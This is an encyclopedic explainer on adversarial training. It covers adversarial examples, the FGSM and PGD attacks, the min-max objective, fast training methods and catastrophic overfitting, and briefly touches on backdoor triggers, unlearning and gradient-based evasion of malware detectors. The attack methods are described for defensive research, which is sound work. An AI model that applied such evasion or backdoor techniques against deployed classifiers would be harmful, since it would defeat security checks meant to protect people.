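# Adversarial training: the min-max defence against worst-case inputs, and its use in generative models and unlearning

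## Worst-case inputs and why ordinary training leaves them

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. As the model trains, an attack algorithm searches for small changes that cause errors, and the model then trains on the changed inputs with the correct answers attached. Researchers developed the method between 2013 and 2017, mainly for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. It has since spread to language models and image generators, where developers also use it to remove unwanted knowledge and secretly planted behaviour.

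### What ordinary training optimises

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the picture is greyscale, and returns a score for each possible label. Most modern models are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Most of the parameters are weights.

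Training starts with roughly random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. For each example, a formula called the loss converts the model's output into a single number that measures how wrong it was. The loss is close to zero if the model gave the right label a high probability, and large if it gave a wrong label a high probability. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

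Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the data, where x is an input and y is its correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that this often produces models with no resistance to inputs chosen to fool them. A classifier that labels 999 photographs in 1,000 correctly has an excellent score whatever it does with the last one, and a picture that never appears in the data doesn't count towards the average at all. If someone changes every pixel of a photograph by a tiny, carefully chosen amount, the result is a picture that would almost never arise by chance. It is therefore missing from the data, and training does not directly lower the loss on it.

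There was still some reason to expect the model to label such a picture correctly, because the picture is extremely close to one that it does label correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the common assumption that a model will give the same label to everything very close to a training example, and finds that this assumption fails for deep networks.

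### How researchers found the weakness

People who build spam filters knew a version of the problem earlier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. For some years afterwards, many people believed that more complicated, nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool.

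Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that idea on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013). The detectors counted keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker cannot easily delete parts of a PDF without breaking it, but adding parts is simple, so the attack could only increase the counts. Like training, the attack used gradients, but it held the detector's parameters fixed and changed the input instead. It computed how the detector's score changed with each keyword count, then raised the counts that made the file look more harmless. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on 100 files, attack that, and do only slightly worse against the real one.

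Neural networks at first looked much safer in these tests, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to a weakness in the attack. The network's score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave no direction and the search stalled. When they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, many more attacks succeeded. Since then, failed attacks have repeatedly made models look more secure than they are.

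Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would switch its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected meaningful changes, to the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they got were almost invisible. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the result, while chosen changes many times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero. A good share of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, a property now known as transfer.

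### The fast gradient sign method and the first adversarial training

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope per pixel instead of one per parameter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

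Goodfellow and colleagues argued that so crude a step works because networks behave too much like linear models. Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 0.8 for a digit of 784 pixels, but about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. No single pixel changes visibly, but every change moves the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

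For a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM finds exactly the worst change of a given size, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% under attack, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The FGSM paper's best-known illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the pixel values change by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

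A cheap attack made it practical to train on its results. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit network and cut its ordinary test error to below 1.2%, from 1.6% without them. Oddly, this helped only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer inside the network as well, and the higher layers seemed to matter most. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly perturbed the input. At every step they computed fresh FGSM examples against the current parameters and minimised an even mix of two losses:

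½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x′, y)

Adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Similar networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of these examples, so the benefit came almost entirely from choosing the direction of the perturbation. However, when the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

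Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples from a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a stated attack, rose from 27.2% to 74.5% against that attack when pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. Clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without an attack, fell by less than one percentage point.

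Kurakin and colleagues then attacked the same network iteratively, taking ten small steps of one brightness level each and recomputing the gradient after every step, within the same limit of 8. Robust accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network, so the training gave almost no protection against this attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later examined this network and found that its loss had become sharply curved around the data points, so a single gradient there was a poor guide to where the loss was high. Training had weakened the one-step attack without removing the damaging inputs. Mądry and colleagues report a more extreme case on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on FGSM examples kept 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).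 They therefore trained against PGD, using a min-max objective in which an attacker raises the loss and the training lowers it.

### Stating what the attacker may do

Robustness is defined relative to the changes an attack is allowed to make. The set of these changes is called the perturbation set, written S. For images, S usually contains every change up to a certain size ε, so defining S also requires a way to measure size.

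An attacker might change a three-pixel picture with brightness values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.80. The changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0. Their ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest single change, 0.04. Their ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04² + 0², which is 0.05. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 would allow the attacker to change all three pixels by 0.04, which has an ℓ2 size of about 0.07 and so would exceed an ℓ2 limit of 0.05. That ℓ2 limit would instead allow a change of 0.05 to a single pixel, which is too large for the ℓ∞ limit. The largest ℓ2 size possible under a given ℓ∞ limit grows with the number of pixels. On a 784-pixel digit, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 allows changes with an ℓ2 size as large as 7. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) lists both measures among the usual ones, together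 with ℓ0, which counts how many pixels have changed.

These measures are mathematically convenient but only loosely match what people see. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet the pixels along its sharp edges change a lot. Conversely, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may alter each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey, and then no classifier could be right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a size limit describes an assumed attacker and is not a complete theory of visual similarity.

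The threat model is the full description of that assumed attacker, covering what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio and colleagues used this scheme in 2013, and the official taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still has separate headings for goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers want any wrong label, while others want a specific one, such as "speed-limit sign" for a stop sign.

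The attacker's knowledge makes the largest practical difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly, while in a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and must either query the model and observe its answers or attack a stand-in model and rely on the attack transferring. Tramèr and colleagues regard black-box security as the more attainable goal for deployed systems and white-box security as the more desirable one. White-box tests are also more informative, because parameters leak and many developers publish theirs, but a white-box score covers only the attacks that testers ran. The 74.5% figure on ImageNet and the 3.0% figure both came from white-box attacks.

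### Language models, image generators and planted behaviour

Adversarial training is now used well beyond classifiers, and attackers can change different things in these other systems. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by repeatedly predicting the next one. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers, whose intermediate outputs are called latent activations. An attacker cannot change a token by 0.01, as they could a pixel, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but embeddings and latent activations can be changed by such small amounts.

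Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the network learns to predict the noise so it can be removed. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into embeddings that guide every step towards what the prompt describes.

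In work on image generators, "adversarial training" is also the usual term for how developers train generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake pictures, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. This training aims for realistic output. It doesn't search for the worst small change to an input, and it doesn't make a GAN resistant to attack. Some diffusion models also use a GAN-style loss, which adds to the confusion. Below, the term refers only to training against worst-case inputs.

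Developers usually modify a large model after its initial training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of data to teach it a task or a way of responding, such as refusing dangerous requests. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model while keeping the rest. A developer might use it to erase a language model's knowledge of how to make weapons, or an image generator's ability to draw in a certain artist's style. An attacker then looks for a prompt, or a small amount of fine-tuning, that restores what was removed.

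A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Biggio and Roli show a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the trigger is present. Unlike the weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is deliberate. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that adversarial training may make a classifier more robust around its ordinary inputs without detecting a backdoor in the training data. To remove a backdoor through training, the defender has to find inputs that activate it, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like.

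## The min-max objective and how PGD training solves it

The first adversarial training methods were recipes: pick an attack, run it on the training data and train on the results. Mądry and colleagues began instead with the property they wanted a model to have, wrote it down as an objective, and then looked for an algorithm that could meet it. The objective is

min_θ E [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

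The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the ordinary training loss, with parameters θ and correct label y, computed on an input x that an attacker has changed by δ. For a picture, δ is a list of numbers, one per pixel value. The maximum over every δ in the perturbation set S is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on this one input. The expected value, E, is the average of those highest losses over all the inputs and labels that the data source produces. The minimum selects the parameters that make this average lowest. If S contained only the change of zero, the formula would reduce to ordinary training.

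The inner maximisation is the search for the worst δ, and the outer minimisation is the search for the best θ. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the defender first commits to a set of parameters, and the attacker then chooses a separate δ for each input. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that this order assumes an attacker who knows the parameters completely, so the objective already includes white-box attacks.

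Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of preparing for the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and to the field of robust optimisation that followed. In 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote min-max objectives for neural networks, but they regarded the inner problem as hard and settled for one-step attacks such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a better attack comes close to solving the inner problem, and that training on its results makes steady progress on the outer one.

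### What a small value would guarantee

If a model's value on this objective is close to zero, allowed changes can fool it on only a small fraction of inputs. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that picks a wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.0069 therefore means that attacks can succeed on at most 1% of inputs, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

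The guarantee covers only perturbations in S, and only inputs from the same source as the data. It also requires the true maximum loss, but an attack algorithm returns one δ, and a worse one may exist. A low loss under attack can therefore come from a robust model or from a poor attack. In the abstract of their paper's first version, Mądry and colleagues promised a guarantee against "any adversary". They narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the version published in 2018.

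A model can have a high loss on an input and still classify it correctly. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives an example with four labels, of which "dog" is correct. One perturbation leads to probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the model is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. Another leads to 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other labels, so the model is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the second perturbation, even though only the first causes an error.

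An attack can avoid the problem by directly targeting the gap between the correct label's score and each wrong label's score. Cevher reports a comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against ten steps of such an attack and the other against ten steps of PGD. At their best points in training, they had almost identical robust accuracy (44.3% and 44.4%) under a separate attack. The choice of loss seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests, although the PGD-trained network lost more of its robustness by the end of training.

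### A worked example with two input values

A linear classifier with two input values can illustrate the procedure because its inner problem has an exact solution. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −1). Its score is the weighted sum of the input values, and it answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.2), with correct label +1, has a score of 2 · 0.5 − 1 · 0.2 = 0.8. The input's margin, the amount by which its score is on the correct side of zero, is therefore also 0.8.

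Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower the first value by ε, since its weight is positive, and to raise the second by ε, since its weight is negative. The score then falls by 2ε + ε, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes:

worst-case margin = 0.8 − 3ε

With ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.4, 0.3) and the margin is 0.5, so the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.3, the worst input is (0.2, 0.5) and the margin is −0.1, so the classifier is wrong. The attack succeeds on this input once ε exceeds 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

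An attack that follows gradients finds the same point. With two labels, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. The loss at x is 0.37, and its gradient with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.31). The gradient's signs are −1 and +1, so a signed step of size 0.1 leads to (0.4, 0.3), where the loss is 0.47 and the margin is 0.5. On a linear model, a single PGD step can find the exact worst case.

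The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at (0.4, 0.3) instead of at (0.5, 0.2). The gradient with respect to the weights at (0.4, 0.3) is (−0.15, −0.11), and a gradient descent step with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about (2.15, −0.89). This raises the worst-case margin for ε = 0.1 from 0.50 to 0.59.

Scaling up all the weights would not help the classifier withstand a larger ε, because the margin and the damage would grow by the same factor. But weights of (2, 0) give a worst-case margin of 1 − 2ε, so the classifier withstands any ε below 0.5. Ignoring the second input value makes the classifier more robust here because that value adds nothing to the correct answer and gives the attacker another value to change.

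### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so one large step can miss the worst input badly. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection restricts the change in each coordinate to between −ε and ε. In the example above, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, the first step changes the input by (−0.06, +0.06) and lowers the margin to 0.62. The second step would bring the total change to (−0.12, +0.12), so the projection reduces it to (−0.1, +0.1), where the margin is 0.5.

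Cevher points out that the name "projected gradient descent" is misleading because the attack increases the loss. When each step uses the sign of the gradient, PGD is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps. Together, the steps must be long enough to cross the set. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at different values of ε, they took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, enough to reach the edge of the set from any starting point inside it.

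PGD training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Move each input to a random starting point within its perturbation set.
3. Take k signed gradient steps on each input, with a projection after every step, while the parameters stay fixed.
4. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the perturbed inputs and the correct labels.
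5. Update the parameters once against that gradient.

According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the random start keeps a network from learning a loss whose gradient misleads the attack exactly at the data points, much like the problem Tramèr and colleagues found after one-step training. Mądry and colleagues use only one random start per input in each batch, because the same input gets a new one on the next pass through the data. They train only on perturbed inputs, but many later developers also include some of the ordinary loss, which tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

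The tutorial chapter includes a small run of this loop on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. After ten passes through the data, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 1.1% of unaltered test digits and 71% of digits under a 20-step PGD attack. After PGD training, the same network design misclassified 0.85% of unaltered digits and 2.8% of attacked ones. Doubling the number of attack steps barely changed the 2.8% figure. The chapter warns that the lower error on unaltered digits is peculiar to MNIST and not typical of adversarial training.

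The chapter also compares how the two networks' losses change around a test digit. The ordinary network's loss rises steeply within a short distance, while the robust network's stays almost flat, both along the gradient and in a random direction. This flatness is some evidence that the training changed the model rather than merely hiding the gradient from the attack, although checking two directions in a 784-dimensional space cannot rule out a steep rise elsewhere.

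### Whether PGD finds the worst input

In theory, the inner problem could be intractable for a deep network. As δ varies, the loss has many peaks, and a method that only increases the loss stops at the first one it reaches. Exact methods are far too slow to run on every example at every training step. Other methods compute an upper bound on the loss, which gives a provable guarantee, but *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that training with PGD tends to produce models that perform better in practice.

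Mądry and colleagues measured how much it matters which local maximum PGD finds. For five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were closely grouped, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks had much lower losses throughout.

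These runs ended about as far apart as random points in the set, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two end points. The loss apparently has many distinct peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that very different parameter settings reach similar losses in ordinary training. If this pattern holds in general, an attacker gains little by searching for one particular peak.

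From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They took the idea of limiting the attacker's means from cryptography, where a system often counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. But running one method 100,000 times cannot rule out an isolated peak that the method almost never reaches. Mądry calls this the key caveat in his talk slides, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*.

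A public competition, the *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), let outside researchers try to refute the conjecture. Madry's group released a network trained with ε = 0.3 and ranked the submitted attacks. PGD with 100 steps and 50 random starts left the network with 89.62% accuracy in November 2017. Researchers submitted a dozen stronger attacks over the next four years, and the best left it with 88.00%, a difference of 162 digits out of 10,000. The conjecture has therefore held up well for this network and this perturbation set, but it fails under other measures of perturbation size. The group's MNIST network seemed to resist large ℓ2 changes only because PGD was bad at finding the harmful ones.

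### Danskin's theorem and where its conditions fail

To update θ in the outer problem, training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the worst δ also changes with θ. PGD training ignores this dependence by treating the perturbed inputs as fixed data and computing an ordinary gradient.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1966, gives conditions under which this shortcut is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. If the loss varies smoothly with θ, S is closed and bounded, and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

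∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The worst-case loss has the same gradient as the ordinary loss at the worst input. In the linear example, this is because the worst change stays at (−ε, +ε) as long as the first weight is positive and the second negative, so a small update to the weights does not alter it. In a deep network the worst δ may shift slightly, but the loss is already at its maximum over δ, so the shift barely changes the loss.

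Deep networks do not fully meet these conditions. Many use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero, so its slope changes abruptly at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice because training almost never lands exactly on such a point.

A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a peak that is not the highest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at such a point is zero, so training cannot proceed even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which PGD's peak is the highest. An update then lowers the loss on a real adversarial example, even if a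 worse one exists elsewhere in S.

They wrongly stated that if several perturbations reach the maximum loss, a small step against the gradient for any one of them will lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To see how such a step can fail, suppose that a model has two parameters and that two perturbations cause equal losses, the first with gradient (1, 2) and the second with gradient (1, −2). A step in the direction (−1, −2), directly against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3. The attacker then switches to the second perturbation, and the worst-case loss rises. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

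The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That conclusion holds for a smooth function, but the worst-case loss can have a kink where several inputs tie for the highest loss. Cevher's lecture gives the absolute value |x| as the simplest example, since it rises in both directions from zero.

Near-ties between perturbations are common, though exact ties may be rare. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. This pattern makes the inner problem look easy, but it also weakens the theoretical case for the outer step.

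Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative that uses several perturbations to find a direction in which the worst-case loss actually falls. On CIFAR-10, this method increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable. However, PGD training still gave better results on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales values inside the network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. The best support for the shortcut comes from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

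### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The training attack took 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger network and 7 steps of size 2, with a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. This limit is usually written as ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the two PGD-trained networks on test images. The transferred examples come from a separately trained copy of each network.

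| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD transferred from a copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

An ordinarily trained version of the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 3.5% under 20-step PGD. PGD training therefore raised accuracy under this attack by about 42 percentage points, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by about 8. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on unaltered images to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

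The table also shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Running 40-step PGD from 20 random starts instead of one lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so a single run misses some adversarial examples. For transferred attacks, accuracy also depends on the network used to create them. The CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy on examples made against an ordinarily trained network, nearly as much as without an attack, but only 64.2% on those made against its PGD-trained copy.

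Part of the MNIST result comes from thresholding pixel values, which would not work on most pictures. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on a pixel's value only if it is above a certain level. Most pixels in these digits are almost black or almost white. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to at least 0.7, so a threshold between those values removes much of the perturbation. Accuracy drops sharply when ε goes slightly above the training value, possibly because the thresholds suit that value exactly. Colour photographs contain many intermediate shades, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy declines more smoothly.

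### Network capacity

Even a perfect training algorithm can only reach the lowest loss its network can achieve. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates data points of different classes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each point becomes the centre of a small box of allowed inputs, and the boundary must avoid all the boxes. This can require a much more complicated boundary, and so a larger network.

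Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by starting with a network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits well from ordinary data gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. Loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew. However, greater size added little robustness without adversarial training. Under ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network with layers ten times as wide had 3.5% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 0.8% for the narrower one.

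PGD training reduced the wider network's average loss on its training adversarial examples from 1.11 to 0.0218. By the ln 2 argument above, it therefore misclassified at most about 3% of them. On new pictures, it was right only 50.0% of the time under the same 7-step attack. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 43.7% for the narrower network. The wider network had almost solved the min-max problem for its training pictures, but it was still far from solving it for the average over the whole data source, on which the guarantee depends.

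Mądry and colleagues concluded that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach", although they described the CIFAR-10 results as "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy under attack has since improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists several methods from 2021 to 2024 with robust accuracy between 66% and 68% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, with eight others ranked higher. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) still called the problem unsolved and estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. In its small study, people labelled about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, and the attack had changed most of the others so much that the original label no longer fitted.

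## How strong the training attack must be, and how robustness is measured

PGD training is slow because each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps, training takes about eight times the usual computation. Training on FGSM examples needs only one attack step, but it can fail completely, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network that had 0.0% accuracy against PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that this network classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 90.3% of unaltered test images.

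Kurakin and colleagues had already seen a network do better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, an odd result they found on ImageNet and named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and always makes the same simple kind of change, so the pattern it adds to an image can reveal the label. The network learns to use this pattern, which is also present when testers run FGSM on new images. PGD produces more varied patterns, which removes the clue. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the perturbation set and FGSM ends up near the PGD solution.

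### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, cut the cost by making each backward pass do two jobs. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the parameters can also compute the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their method works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images, and run one forward and one backward pass.
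2. Update the parameters with the parameter gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Do this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

Dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the total computation level. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.5%, and clean accuracy was about one point lower. With m = 2, robust accuracy was 33.4%.

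### One-step training from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack steps start from a nonzero perturbation. They therefore returned to FGSM but started it from a random point in the perturbation set, took one signed step of size 1.25ε and clipped the result. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 0.0% when FGSM training started from the unaltered image and 46.1% when it started from a random point.

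This method reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, whereas the original PGD training code needed 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from two other techniques Wong and colleagues used: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data. With the same two techniques, 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack made training a little under three times as fast. PGD training reached 50.7% when run for 69 minutes.

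The one-step method was also sensitive to step size. Raising it from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.0% again. Wong and colleagues found that in such runs the network first becomes somewhat robust, then suddenly loses all its robustness. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

### Why the collapse happens

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one FGSM training run through the collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

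FGSM finds the exact worst case if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set, as in a linear model. Untrained networks nearly meet this condition, so FGSM training works at first. Once the gradient varies sharply within the set, a single step no longer leads to a high loss, and the network is effectively training on easy examples. This can happen even in a network with one layer of four filters. In that network, the cause was one filter that had learned to amplify fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment between gradients within the set from 0.08 to 0.71.

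Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the allowed set, where each pixel changes by exactly ε. This did not reduce robust accuracy, which was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, against 45.6% for the random-start method. Training with random starts worked up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 it also collapsed, and robust accuracy was zero.

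Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor alignment to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )]

Here η is a random perturbation from the set and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which removed much of FGSM's speed advantage. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) later showed that adding noise to the images also keeps the loss close to linear and prevents the collapse, without the penalty.

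### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of different sizes to attack a collapsed network that had trained with steps of 8/255. The network did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against smaller steps of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist changes of particular sizes but not those in between. Their warning signal for the collapse compares the gradients at the start and end of the attack step, both of which training already computes. In one run, the signal began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their training method shortens the attack steps when the loss becomes more curved and also varies them at random.

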